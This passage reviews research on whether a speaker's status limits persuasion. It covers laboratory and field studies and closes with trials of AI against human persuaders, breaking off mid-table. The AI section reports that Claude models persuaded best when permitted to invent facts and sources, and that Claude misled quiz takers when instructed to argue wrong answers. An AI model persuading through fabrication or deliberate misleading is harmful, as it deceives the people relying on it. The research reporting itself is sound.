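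In 1966 Stephen Bochner and Chester Insko used a wider range. Their participants read an essay recommending anywhere from eight hours of sleep a night to none, attributed to either a Nobel Prize-winning physiologist or the director of a YMCA. The director's influence peaked when he recommended three hours and declined as he went lower. The laureate's influence kept rising until he recommended one hour, then dropped sharply at zero. Nemecek notes that this drop was not statistically significant and that a straight line fitted the laureate's results well.

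This is the best laboratory support for the strong claim. By asking for more, the director could get only so much change, and he reached that point earlier than the laureate did. But even a perfectly reasonable reader would produce this pattern. Suppose she thinks eight hours is right. For a recommendation close to her own view, she gives odds of 512 to 1 that the laureate's advice is sound and 64 to 1 that the director's is. She halves those odds for every hour by which the advice falls short of eight. Her new estimate is an average of eight and the recommended number, weighted by the probability that the advice is sound. These figures are invented, and chosen so that the peaks come where Bochner and Insko found them:

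| Hours recommended | Hours she moves for the laureate | Hours she moves for the director |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 5.6 | 2.3 |
| 0 | 5.3 | 1.6 |

Here, the director can get at most 3.3 hours by changing the number alone, and the laureate can get at most 5.6. Suppose the director adds three independent facts that she can check, each twice as likely if his advice is sound as if it isn't. Together they multiply her odds by eight, so 64 to 1 becomes 512 to 1, and he now moves her exactly as far as the laureate did. The laureate could use the same facts to move her further still, so he keeps an advantage, but the director is no longer limited to 3.3 hours.

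Bochner and Insko varied the source and the recommended hours of sleep but not the strength of the case, so the director never had a better argument to offer for a more startling conclusion. Their result shows how extreme a claim could get before one short essay became less persuasive under each author's name. It doesn't show the most that a YMCA director could ever persuade anyone of. If the drop in the laureate's persuasiveness at zero hours was real, it also suggests that eminence doesn't make a claim persuasive when everyone knows it is absurd.

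An extreme view is usually also surprising. If m is the position in the message, a is the reader's own position and e is the position she expects this speaker to take, then the message's extremity is m − a and its surprise is m − e, so changing m changes both. Nemecek ran an experiment with 183 students at a small college that held each quantity constant while varying the other. Extremity had an effect of its own, although he had suspected that only surprise mattered.

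A speaker can also make up for low standing by arguing a surprising position. Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966) had either a convicted mobster or a prosecutor argue for or against giving law enforcement more power. Each was more persuasive when he argued against his own interest. When both argued for more power, the mobster did slightly better than the prosecutor, but not significantly so. In the testimony formula, a is the probability that an unreliable speaker would say this anyway, and it is very low for a mobster who wants stronger police.

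### When the listener has something at stake

Psychologists proposed two theories around 1980 to explain why the speaker matters more on some occasions than on others. In Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, people who are able and motivated to think about a message take the central route to persuasion, which means they weigh its arguments. People who lack the knowledge, time or interest take the peripheral route and rely on simple cues, such as whether the speaker is an expert. Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model separates working through the arguments from using rules of thumb, such as that experts are usually right. In her model, people can do both at once, and they make about as much effort as they need to feel confident.

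Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, tested the idea on 145 students at the University of Missouri. The students heard a recording arguing that final-year students should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject. Some were told that the requirement might start the following year, and others that it might start in ten years, after they had left. The supposed author was either the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, chaired by a Princeton professor, or a class at a local high school. The recording contained either eight strong arguments (for example, that the exam had reversed a decline in test scores at other universities) or eight weak ones (for example, that a friend of the author had taken the exam and now had a prestigious job).

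Overall, the commission's name raised agreement by 0.42 and strong arguments raised it by 0.72, in units close to standard deviations. If the two effects add, strong arguments from the high-school class produced about 0.3 more agreement than weak ones from the commission. The name had a significant effect only on students whom the exam would never affect, while the quality of the arguments had a larger effect on those who might have to take it.

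The design also allows a rough test of whether low standing limits how persuasive a source can be. If it does, strong arguments should have helped the high-school class less than they helped the commission. Petty and colleagues found no significant difference, but with 145 people spread over eight conditions, they could easily have missed a moderate one. Eight decent arguments also may not have been enough to reach the limit.

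The students also rated how qualified the author was, from 1 to 11. The commission scored 6.8 and the class 5.7, a difference of 1.1. Authors with strong arguments scored 7.6 and those with weak arguments 4.9, a difference of 2.7. So the strength of the arguments affected the ratings more than the author's identity did, even though the students knew who the author supposedly was. A speaker seems able to gain credibility by arguing well, at least over the length of one recording.

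Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, varied how likable the speaker was. In her first experiment, 207 students at the University of Massachusetts read an interview with an administrator who either praised undergraduates or called them immature. He then gave two or six arguments for sleeping less or for a three-term year. Some students expected to discuss that topic at a later session, which gave them a reason to form an accurate opinion.

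On a 15-point scale, students who did not expect to discuss the topic moved 2.6 points toward the likable administrator's position and 1.2 points toward the unlikable one's. Students who expected a discussion moved 2.5 and 1.9 points, a difference that could be due to chance. The largest shift, 3.3 points, was among students who expected a discussion and read six arguments from the unlikable administrator, who had insulted them. Ten days later, students who had not expected a discussion had lost about a third of the change the likable administrator had produced, while those who had expected one had kept theirs.

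The statistical support for the theory is weaker than this pattern suggests. Likability had a significant effect in one group and not in the other, but the difference between those two effects was not significant (p = 0.25). Chaiken got a clearer result in a second experiment with 80 students in Toronto. When the topic would not affect the students, one argument from a likable man moved them 4.7 points, while five arguments from an unlikable man moved them only 2.2. When the topic would affect them, the unlikable man's five arguments moved them slightly more than the likable man's one, by 3.7 points against 2.8.

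A 1983 experiment comes closer to testing status in the ordinary sense. According to Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model*, Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann made up a magazine advertisement in which either a celebrity or an ordinary person endorsed a product. People who expected to choose that sort of product soon responded to the quality of the claims, while those who didn't responded to the celebrity.

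If these results are right, low status hurts a speaker most when the audience isn't paying much attention. Better arguments won't help much then, because the audience isn't weighing them. The strong claim may be roughly true in such cases, but the limit comes from inattention and would disappear if the listeners came to care about the question.

### How much the source matters on average

Wilson and Sherrell (1993), in *Source effects in communication and persuasion research*, pooled the published experiments that varied the source of a message. They found that changing the source accounted for 9% of the variation in how people responded, and for 16% in experiments that compared experts with non-experts.

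Those averages cover only studies that reported significant findings, which makes them too high. Suppose the true effect of a credible source is 0.35 standard deviations, or about 3% of the variance. With 30 people in each of two groups, an observed difference has to reach about 0.52 standard deviations to be significant. Only about a quarter of such experiments would, by chance, find a difference that large, and their average would be nearly 0.7, or about 10% of the variance. Selection alone could therefore turn a true 3% into roughly the 9% that Wilson and Sherrell reported.

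The assumed 0.35 is the average already mentioned, which comes from Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel, in *The Effects of Source Credibility* (2010). They did not require significant results, and analysed 53 sets of data with 4,502 participants. They included only experiments that measured attitudes at least twice after the message, typically about two weeks apart. They also sorted the experiments by whether the audience was likely to have had an attitude already, as people do about capital punishment but not about an invented product, and by how much the audience probably knew. The table gives the advantage of a credible source over a less credible one, in standard deviations:

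| Audience | Straight after the message | At the later measurement |
|---|---|---|
| No prior attitude, little or moderate knowledge | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| No prior attitude, much knowledge | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Prior attitude, little or moderate knowledge | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Prior attitude, much knowledge | 0.24 | 0.16 |

On a 0–100 scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, the credible source's advantage starts at 19 points in the top row and 6 in the bottom row. A speaker's standing therefore matters most when introducing people to something new, and much less in an old argument such as the one over capital punishment. Repetition also narrowed the gap. Among people with no prior attitude, the credible source's advantage was 0.78 when they met the message once and 0.53 when they met it more than once. Distrusted speakers are apparently at less of a disadvantage when they can repeat their arguments,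 perhaps because listeners have had time to think about what they said.

These figures also cast some doubt on the two-route theories. Among people who already had an attitude, the source mattered just as much when the topic affected them personally (0.33) as when it didn't (0.31). However, the pool did not include the experiments by Petty and colleagues or by Chaiken. Kumkale and colleagues also had to judge from each topic how much its audience had at stake, whereas Petty and colleagues varied this on purpose. Even so, the figures are a reason not to assume that people ignore a speaker's standing whenever an issue is important.

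### What is left after a few weeks

In the four weeks after the Yale students read the articles, their agreement with the trusted sources fell by 10.7 percentage points and their agreement with the distrusted ones rose by 7.4. The net change from before the experiment was then 12.3% for the trusted sources and 14.0% for the distrusted ones, so the trusted sources no longer had an advantage.

The sleeper effect is a delayed rise in the influence of a distrusted source. Hovland and two colleagues first reported one during the Second World War, when an army film seemed to influence soldiers more after nine weeks than after five days. The usual explanation is that people stop connecting the message with its source. They may still remember that Pravda wrote the article, but they no longer think of Pravda when they think about submarines.

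Gillig and Greenwald (1974), in *Is It Time to Lay the Sleeper Effect to Rest?*, found no sleeper effect in seven experiments with 656 people in total. They used messages against penicillin, against annual medical check-ups and in favour of huge doses of vitamin C. The distrusted source in the first two was a "nature therapist" hostile to modern medicine, and in the later ones they warned people that the message might not be factual. The distrusted messages did not become more persuasive over the following two weeks, although the experiments were large enough to detect a rise of half a point on a 15-point scale with 95% probability.

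They did find a significant fall in the influence of trusted sources, and argued that this could explain the earlier results too. Researchers after the war had reported that the gap between trusted and distrusted sources closed over time, which they called a sleeper effect, but none had shown a significant rise in the distrusted source's influence by itself. The wartime finding rested on only some of the questions the soldiers answered.

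Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues (1988) then ran a long series of experiments, reported in *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects*, to find out when the effect occurs. It appeared mostly when people read the message before learning that its source was unreliable. People who knew beforehand presumably gave the arguments less attention, so they had less to remember once the warning faded.

Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, combined 72 sets of data and found that distrusted messages became more persuasive over time by 0.08 or 0.09 standard deviations, or about two points on the 0–100 scale. The increase was larger when the warning came after the message, when people were able or motivated to think about the message, and when both message and warning had strong effects at first.

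One of the experiments they included, by Gruder and colleagues in 1978, shows why the last condition matters. Participants read an argument for a four-day working week and then a disclaimer. The disclaimer eliminated the argument's immediate effect, and agreement later rose by 0.44. For a second message, about a traffic rule, the disclaimer removed only part of the effect, and agreement did not rise later.

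The sleeper effect exists, but it is small and occurs only under particular conditions. Low-status speakers gain more over time from the fading influence of credible speakers than from the sleeper effect itself. Kumkale and colleagues found that a credible source's average advantage fell from 0.35 standard deviations immediately after the message to 0.21 later. This decline doesn't help a low-status speaker who needs people to act at once, such as by voting or making a payment, because high-status speakers still have their full advantage then.

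Reminding people who the speaker was can also restore the advantage. In a 1953 experiment by Kelman and Hovland, the trusted source started with an advantage of 0.35. Three weeks later it was 0.02 among people who weren't reminded who the speaker was and 0.75 among people who were. People who meet a speaker every day are in effect always being reminded who he is, so their trust or distrust continues to affect how well he persuades them.

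Albarracin, Kumkale and Vento (2017), in *How people can become persuaded by weak messages presented by credible communicators*, found that weak messages from credible sources can become more persuasive over time. They expected this when people had paid attention to who was speaking rather than to the arguments, and so remembered that an authority had been in favour.

### Students, short texts and borrowed measures of status

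Nearly all of these experiments used students, most of them American, who took part for course credit or because they happened to be in the lecture room. Students might defer to a Nobel laureate more than other adults do, or they might have more practice at judging arguments. The average year of publication in Kumkale and Albarracín's collection was 1979, and people's trust in newspapers, universities and governments may have changed a good deal since then.

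The groups were also small. In that collection, the groups that received the distrusted message averaged 27 people, too few to reliably detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. A single experiment is therefore weak evidence, whether it finds no difference between sources or a huge one. The pooled averages are more trustworthy, but they combine experiments whose results varied more than chance would explain.

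Participants typically read a page or two, or listened to a recording, and could not ask questions or object. A low-status speaker might be more persuasive in conversation, where he can find out what the listener doubts and respond to it, or less persuasive if the listener asks how he knows what he claims.

A more basic problem is that hardly any of these researchers set out to vary status. Most varied expertise or trustworthiness, and Chaiken varied likability. The physiologist in the sleep experiment had a Nobel Prize, but he presumably also knew far more about sleep than a YMCA director. If his knowledge was what persuaded people, which it might have been, an unknown physiologist would have done equally well. An experimenter could separate status from knowledge by comparing a famous person who knows nothing about sleep with an obscure sleep researcher. The celebrity advertisement is a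 step in that direction, and field studies of prestige go further because the people in them have real standing in their communities. None of these experiments gave a speaker any power over his audience, so they did not test the effect of dominance.

No one tried to find the best message that a low-status speaker could deliver. The strong arguments in the Missouri recording were those that had prompted mostly favourable thoughts from students in a pretest, and the weak ones were those the students had mostly argued against. To look for a limit, an experimenter would have to keep improving the high-school class's case until further improvements no longer made it more persuasive, then check whether the same improvements still helped when the case came from the Carnegie Commission.

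## Field evidence on prestige, endorsement and familiarity

Field studies can test speakers whose standing is real, such as a Nobel laureate, a sitting politician or a pop star with a million followers. People may react differently to these speakers than students do to a page with an invented byline. Some field studies measure whether a speaker's standing changes what people believe, while others measure whether it changes how highly they rate his work, whether they pay attention to him, or what they do. A speaker usually needs people's attention to persuade them, but getting it doesn't mean he has persuaded them.

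### Why correlations between rank and influence mislead

High-ranking people are influential, but they could be influential even if nobody cared about rank. Suppose a firm has 100 employees. Half are good at arguing and win 60% of their arguments, and the other half win 40%. The firm promotes 40 of the good arguers and 10 of the bad ones. The promoted staff then win 56% of their arguments and everyone else wins 44%, even though no one has deferred to a superior. Knowledge could produce the same gap if it gets people both promoted and believed.

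The same problem affects research on politicians. Broockman and Butler (2017), in *The Causal Effects of Elite Position-Taking on Voter Attitudes*, discuss a study of the debates between Jimmy Carter and Gerald Ford, in which viewers tended to adopt their favourite candidate's position on unemployment insurance. Carter's supporters might have deferred to him, or his arguments might have convinced them because they shared his values. A survey that measures opinions before and after a debate can't distinguish these explanations.

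High-status people also choose when to speak and whether to use their names. *Nudging science towards fairer evaluations* examined 156,015 submissions to 57 journals after their publisher, IOP Publishing, began encouraging authors to remove their names. More eminent authors were less likely to do so, so a simple comparison of named and anonymous papers would partly compare eminent authors with obscure ones. Celebrities may likewise prefer causes that are already becoming popular. Researchers can avoid these problems only by deciding at random whose name people see.

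### A Nobel laureate and a novice

Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, used a real finance paper to test whether an author's prestige affects peer review. The paper was by Vernon Smith, a 2002 Nobel laureate in economics with about 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same institute with 42. The editor of a finance journal invited 3,299 researchers to review the paper, and they saw Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name. The paper wasn't online, so they couldn't look up who wrote it.

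Huber and colleagues included an author's name in some invitations to test whether it affected people's willingness to review. To compare the evaluations, they used 313 reports from people whose invitations were anonymous and who saw a name, if any, only on the manuscript. Otherwise, the reviews might have differed because different people agreed to write them.

| Name shown | Agreed to review | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
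|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 28.5% | 65.4% | 9.9% |
| None | 30.7% | 48.2% | 23.6% |
| Smith | 38.5% | 22.6% | 58.8% |

Smith's name made people somewhat more willing to read the paper and much more willing to approve of it. About a fifth of reviewers who thought Inoua had written the paper agreed that the data supported the conclusions, compared with about three-fifths of those who thought Smith had.

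If reviewers' opinions follow a bell curve, the difference in rejections is about 1.1 standard deviations, around three times the average effect of a credible source in laboratory experiments. That's surprising, because the two-route theories predict that an author's name matters least to specialists who can read the whole argument. Reviewers with many citations of their own were swayed as much as the rest.

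One explanation is that a research paper's quality is hard to judge. Reviewers who saw no name split almost evenly on whether to reject this one. Smith's record is then useful evidence, particularly about things a reviewer can't check, such as how carefully the authors handled their data. But reviewers also rated the figures and tables higher when Smith's name was on the paper, even though they could see those for themselves. Huber and colleagues compare this to the halo effect, in which a good impression of someone spreads to unrelated judgements about them.

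This is probably the best field evidence for the weak claim, that higher status makes the same message more persuasive. But it is one paper with one pair of names, which may suggest different nationalities as well as different ranks. The experiment measured how reviewers judged the paper more than what they believed, since nobody asked them whether they had changed their minds about how markets work. It also can't separate the effect of Smith's prestige from that of his expertise, because he has more of both.

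The anonymous paper did better than the one with Inoua's name on it, so having no known rank may be better than having a low one. A low-status speaker might gain by not saying who he is. People who agreed to review the paper after seeing Inoua's name in the invitation were more lenient than those who learned it later. A low-status speaker may get a smaller audience, but those who choose to listen are likely to be more sympathetic.

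### Statements that nobody can check

*The Einstein effect provides global evidence for scientific source credibility effects* (Hoogeveen, Haaf and colleagues, 2022) tested statements that sounded profound but meant nothing, so unlike a research paper, they contained no reasons. The 10,195 participants, from 24 countries, each saw one statement attributed to a scientist and another attributed to a spiritual guru, with the statements randomly assigned to the two sources.

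On a seven-point scale, people rated the scientist's nonsense 0.70 points more credible than the guru's on average. Of the participants, 76% rated the scientist at or above the midpoint, and 55% rated the guru that high. The scientist was ahead in every country. The gap was smaller among more religious people, but only by 0.21 points for each standard deviation of religiosity. On that trend, it would disappear only for someone more than three standard deviations above average.

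The gap was about 0.41 standard deviations, close to the laboratory average, even though people had only the source to judge the statements by. But a guru has some status, and a comparison with a bus driver might have produced a bigger difference. Every statement also had a named source, so we can't tell whether the scientist's name helped or the guru's name hurt, as with Oppenheimer and Pravda in the Yale experiment.

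The speaker's status changed how credible people rated the statements, but it's less clear that it changed what they believed. The median rating was the midpoint, which many participants may have used to mean that they didn't know. Participants paid similar attention to both statements, spending 28.3 seconds on the scientist's and 27.0 on the guru's, and remembered the words about equally well. The scientist also appeared in front of a chalkboard and the guru in front of stars, so part of the effect might have come from the pictures.

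### Politicians and arguments

Broockman and Butler persuaded eight Democratic state legislators in the American Midwest to send constituents letters with randomly chosen contents. They first surveyed the constituents so that each letter could state a position its recipient did not already hold. A week after the letters arrived, callers asked the constituents about the same policies in what seemed to be an unrelated survey.

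In an experiment with one legislator, a letter moved opinion towards his position by 6.3 points on a 0–100 scale, compared with no letter. The other seven legislators sent three kinds of letter: one took no position on policy, one stated a position with hardly any justification, and one added several sentences of argument. Compared with the letter that took no position, the brief statement moved opinion by 3.9 points and the longer argument by 2.2, though the difference between the two could easily be chance. Legislators did not become noticeably less popular with people who had disagreed with them.

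These results fit the strong claim, because the legislators changed people's beliefs and their arguments added nothing measurable. But no constituent got a letter from an ordinary resident, so no one knows how much of the effect came from the legislator's standing. Many recipients may also have skipped the arguments, since only about 60% of those asked remembered receiving a letter. And the experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit from arguing. If the groups were about equal in size, the longer letter could have been anywhere from about five points less effective than the short one to one and a half points more effective.

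State legislators are not very prestigious. WashU's *Politicians have power to change voters’ minds, study shows* (2014) reports that Butler would expect larger effects from the president or a member of Congress, because many people barely know who represents them in the state legislature. This is a reasonable guess that the experiment didn't test.

Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), in *Partisans’ receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, used the most prominent politicians available, Donald Trump and Joe Biden, in a large survey experiment. They showed American partisans messages with arguments and evidence, drawn from a set of 48 covering 24 policy issues, and told some participants that their own party's leader took the opposite side.

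The leader's position influenced people's attitudes but did not make the arguments noticeably less effective. In *Have we become too partisan to be swayed?*, Rand describes people as treating the leader's position and the arguments as separate pieces of evidence and combining them. Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, reanalysed the data and got the same results.

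Bayes' rule gives much the same pattern. Suppose a voter thinks a policy is 50% likely to work. An argument for it with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 raises her belief to 60%. If her party leader's opposition first halves her odds, her belief falls to 33%, and the argument then raises it to 43%. The leader's opposition leaves her less convinced, but the argument moves her by about ten points in both cases.

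So an eminent opponent doesn't seem to stop other people's arguments from working, at least when he only states his opinion. In ordinary politics he would give arguments too, which might weaken theirs more. The experiment varied the status of someone who disagreed with the message, not of the person delivering it, so it tests the strong claim only indirectly.

High status also doesn't guarantee much persuasion. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 experiments on 34,000 Americans during the 2016 presidential campaign. Participants watched one or two of 49 campaign advertisements or, as a control, a car insurance advertisement. On average, a campaign advertisement changed ratings of the candidate by 0.05 on a five-point scale, equivalent to a little over one point out of a hundred. It changed voting intentions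 by 0.7 percentage points, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Advertisements from outside groups worked about as well as those from the candidates' own campaigns. The sponsor therefore didn't matter much, but this doesn't compare high and low status. The small effects are more informative. Presidential candidates are among the most prominent people in the country and can hire the best advertising professionals, yet one more advertisement barely changed viewers' beliefs about them. Most viewers already had an opinion of Hillary Clinton and Trump, and laboratory experiments find that the source matters least when people have already made up their minds. If persuasion on such questions has a ceiling, it probably depends more on the audience's existing views than on the speaker's rank.

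### Getting an audience and changing its mind

Famous people reach more listeners, which makes them influential even if each listener treats them like anyone else. *Do Celebrity Endorsements Matter?* (Alatas, Chandrasekhar and colleagues, 2023) separated a celebrity's reach from the effect of the celebrity's name. The researchers recruited 37 Indonesian celebrities, nine organisations and 1,032 ordinary people, mostly students, all of whom agreed to have messages about vaccination posted from their Twitter accounts.

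The experiment relied on how Twitter displayed retweets in 2015 and 2016. Users saw who had written the message and who had passed it to them, but no one in between. The researchers chose at random whether a celebrity posted a message as its author or retweeted one from a student. When a fan retweeted the message, the fan's followers saw the celebrity's name only if the celebrity was the author. These followers were equally far from the celebrity in both cases, so a difference in their reactions would come from the name rather than the celebrity's reach.

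Users liked or retweeted messages 72% more often when they could see the celebrity's name. Fans might have passed on messages with and without the name to different people, so the researchers also made some accounts retweet at random. The effect was similar in that much smaller sample, but not statistically significant (p = 0.12).

The celebrities' direct followers, who saw the celebrity's name either way, were three times as likely to like or retweet a message when the celebrity was its author as when the celebrity had only passed it on. Passing on someone else's message apparently gives it only part of the celebrity's influence.

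But reach mattered far more than either of these effects. The celebrities averaged about 263,000 followers and the ordinary participants 511, so a celebrity's message started with an audience about 500 times as large. In peer review, by contrast, Smith's name got his paper only a few more readers but a much better reception. A limit on reach is easier to get around than a limit on how much each listener can be persuaded, because an unknown speaker can still reach many people by buying advertisements or talking to them separately.

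Likes and retweets show attention and approval but not belief, so Alatas and colleagues telephoned 2,441 Twitter users after a randomly chosen half of the celebrities had posted their messages. About 15 extra messages over a month made people 4% more likely to know that Indonesia makes its own vaccines, a rise of roughly two percentage points. This mattered to the campaign because Muslims in Indonesia regard domestic vaccines as halal. The messages did not measurably improve knowledge of three other topics. Nor did they measurably change people's own vaccination decisions, though the survey could have missed a sizeable change. People did report more vaccinations among neighbours, friends and relatives.

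All of these comparisons compared seeing more messages from celebrities with seeing fewer. They suggest that the campaign had some effect on belief, but not that it worked better than the same number of messages from students would have.

Sharing is a poor measure of persuasion. Citing a medical authority made people 27% less likely to retweet a message, although a source should make the claim more credible. Alatas and colleagues suggest that people share things partly to show that they can recognise good information, and get less credit for it when a health ministry has already vouched for the message. A celebrity's post might impress more people than it convinces, while the reverse might be true of an anonymous post.

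### Texts from friends

Friends can influence people without having any particular rank. Schein, Vafa and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Effects of Friend-to-Friend Texting on Turnout*, studied Outvote, an app that helped people text their friends about voting in the 2018 American midterm elections. Users listed friends to contact, and the app randomly skipped about 5% of them.

Many users gave up before finishing their lists, and some went back to friends the app had skipped. In the main sample of 27,464 registered voters, users texted 43% of the friends the app hadn't skipped and 17% of those it had. Turnout was 78.9% among all the friends who weren't skipped and 75.9% among all those who were. The 3.0-point difference in turnout came from a 25.4-point difference in the share who got a text, so the estimated effect of a text is 3.0 divided by 0.254, or 11.9 points. This estimate applies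 to people who got a text only because the app didn't skip them. After adjusting for age, voting history and other characteristics, Schein and colleagues put the effect at 8.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 to 15.3.

By comparison, mass texts from organisations had an average effect of 0.44 points. Eloquence can't explain the difference, because about 98% of the friends' messages used the app's standard wording or something very close to it. But the figures come from different studies with different voters, and no one randomly assigned the same text to come from a friend or a stranger. The interval around the estimate for friends' messages is also wide enough to include a fairly modest effect.

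If friends do have an advantage, it may be mostly in influencing what people do. Everyone in the study had already registered to vote, and many presumably thought voting was a good idea. They may have needed only a reminder, or not wanted to disappoint the friend who sent it. Voting for either reason is closer to compliance than to a change of belief. A stranger may therefore be at a disadvantage in getting people to turn up somewhere, even with better wording, but still be able to convince them of a fact.

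### Whether low standing makes good arguments useless

A field test of the strong claim would have to vary both the speaker's standing and the quality of the message. Huber and colleagues used a single manuscript, and Broockman and Butler varied the arguments but not the sender's standing.

In the peer-review study, about 35% of reviewers still recommended something better than rejection when the paper appeared under Inoua's name, and a better paper might have persuaded some of the rest.

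*You Understand, So I Understand* (2025) comes closer to separating expertise from prestige. Participants read about a new scientific finding, reported by either a local newspaper or an academic journal. Telling some of them that experts understood the finding and could explain it made them more likely to believe it was real, to trust the source, and to feel that they understood the finding better themselves.

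The experts' understanding had a bigger effect when the report came from the local newspaper than when it came from the journal. If low standing limited how much people would accept, the newspaper should have gained less from expert backing. This suggests that expertise can partly make up for a lack of prestige. However, the journal may have started with higher ratings and had less room to improve. Readers must also still take the experts' understanding on trust; it is not an argument they can check.

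## Direct trials of AI against human persuaders

If the strong claim is true, an AI in a chat window should struggle against skilled human persuaders. Until about 2025, studies mostly found AI and human persuaders about equally persuasive. In more recent trials, AI has usually won, even against world champion debaters and professional fundraisers, but those trials did not compare it with anyone the audience already knew and respected.

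### The years of rough parity

*Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?* (Huang and Wang, 2023) pooled 121 experiments, with 53,977 participants in total, that compared human communicators with artificial ones such as virtual assistants, robot journalists and AI doctors. The AI was as persuasive as the humans overall, but less effective at changing what people intended to do. The review came out less than a year after ChatGPT, so most of the systems tested were presumably much cruder than today's chatbots.

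In April 2024 Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, tested arguments of about 250 words written by people and by its models. They covered 28 topics that few people have firm views on, such as ethical guidelines for space exploration. Participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument for it, and rated it again. Each generation of Claude was more persuasive than the one before. The newest, Claude 3 Opus, was slightly less persuasive than the human writers, but the difference could have been due to chance. The writers were competing for a bonus but weren't experts. Anthropic gave its models four instructions, and their arguments were most persuasive under the one that let them make up facts and sources.

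In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models keep getting more persuasive as they get larger. Their 24 models ranged from 70 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to an assumed 300 billion or more. Each model wrote messages of 150 to 250 words on ten American policy issues. The researchers randomly assigned 25,982 American adults to read one of these messages, a message by a human researcher, or nothing.

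A model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 points on a 0–100 scale. In the planned analysis, making a model ten times larger added about 2.9 points. A curve that levels off fitted the results better, and on that curve a model with three trillion parameters would move opinion less than one point more than a model with 300 billion. None of the models was significantly more persuasive than the human researchers. The larger models may have done better mainly because they wrote coherently and stayed on topic, which the best models already did every time.

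The humans and the models all had the same 250-word limit, so this apparent ceiling on AI persuasion might equally have been a limit on how persuasive anyone can be in one short message. A defender of the strong claim could still reasonably have cited it as evidence.

*A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) covers the seven studies that met its criteria in a search up to May 2025, with 17,422 participants in total. The average difference in persuasiveness between language models and humans was 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. But the results varied more than chance would explain, and the models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the average mixes weak models with much stronger ones.

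Chen, Kalla and Le had earlier found campaign advertisements about as persuasive as an older version of Claude, but in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), they found newer models more persuasive. In August 2025, some participants talked with one of four newer models about whether illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower fees that state colleges charge local residents. The conversations raised the share of people in favour by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video of a human advocate. Grok 4, the least persuasive of the four models, raised it by 18.8 points.

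On a second issue, the minimum wage, the video failed to load, so Chen and colleagues took the advertisement's effect from their earlier study and adjusted it for differences between the two groups of participants. The advertisement's estimated effect was 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for AI. The paper's two experiments had 19,145 participants in total, so chance is unlikely to explain AI's lead. However, the advertisement lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while a typical chatbot wrote about 600 words and could answer objections. Some of AI's lead may come from having a conversation, which a human could also do.

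### Persuaders with money at stake

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, compared human persuaders with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the same chat interface. Participants took a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers, and earned money for being right. A human tried to steer the answers of 354 participants, and Claude tried to steer those of another 354. On each question, the software told the persuader whether to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Human persuaders earned money when a quiz taker chose the answer they had argued for. Quiz takers knew that their chat partner might be an AI and might not be helpful.

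Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time and the answer a human persuader argued for 59.9% of the time. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the questions right. When the persuader argued for the right answer, accuracy rose to 82.4% with Claude and 78.0% with a human. When the persuader argued for the wrong answer, accuracy fell to 55.1% with Claude and 62.4% with a human.

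A second model, DeepSeek v3, was significantly better than humans only at misleading people. This comparison is weaker because Liu and colleagues tested DeepSeek in a separate study and had to compare its quiz takers with the humans in the first one.

Claude's lead also shrank during the quiz. It started at about 13 percentage points and fell by about one with each question, which would leave about four by the tenth. The fall came mostly from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. After quiz takers stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it, compliance with Claude dropped from 72.6% to 60.5%. The same experience with a human partner made almost no difference (60.0% before and 59.1% after).

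These findings were exploratory, but they fit the testimony formula, under which a listener who catches a speaker in an error should consider him less reliable. Claude began the quiz with no reputation and developed a poor one within minutes because the experimenters had told it to mislead people about half the time. An AI that always argued for the right answer might have kept or increased its lead.

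### Tournament winners, debaters and canvassers

The human persuaders in the quiz had a reason to try, but nobody had chosen them for their skill. Hackenburg and colleagues looked for the best human persuaders. Their four experiments, first published in June 2026 and revised that November, cover 18,978 conversations with 6,923 persuadees. The first three used the text conversations about British policy proposals described earlier. The AI persuaders were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, told to rely on information, the approach that had worked best in an earlier test of 19 models.

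The human persuaders came from four sources. The first was a group of ordinary people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. The second was a tournament that Hackenburg and colleagues ran for this purpose, in which 1,154 people competed over three weeks and four rounds. The researchers invited roughly the top tenth to take part.

The third group was 56 competitive debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four had been world champions. The debaters voted on which policies to argue for, and the other human persuaders then had to use the same list. The fourth group was canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically had about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The fifth group was 43 of the debaters, who came back after coaching.

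| Persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Preparation | Persuasive effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 | 4 days' notice, 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
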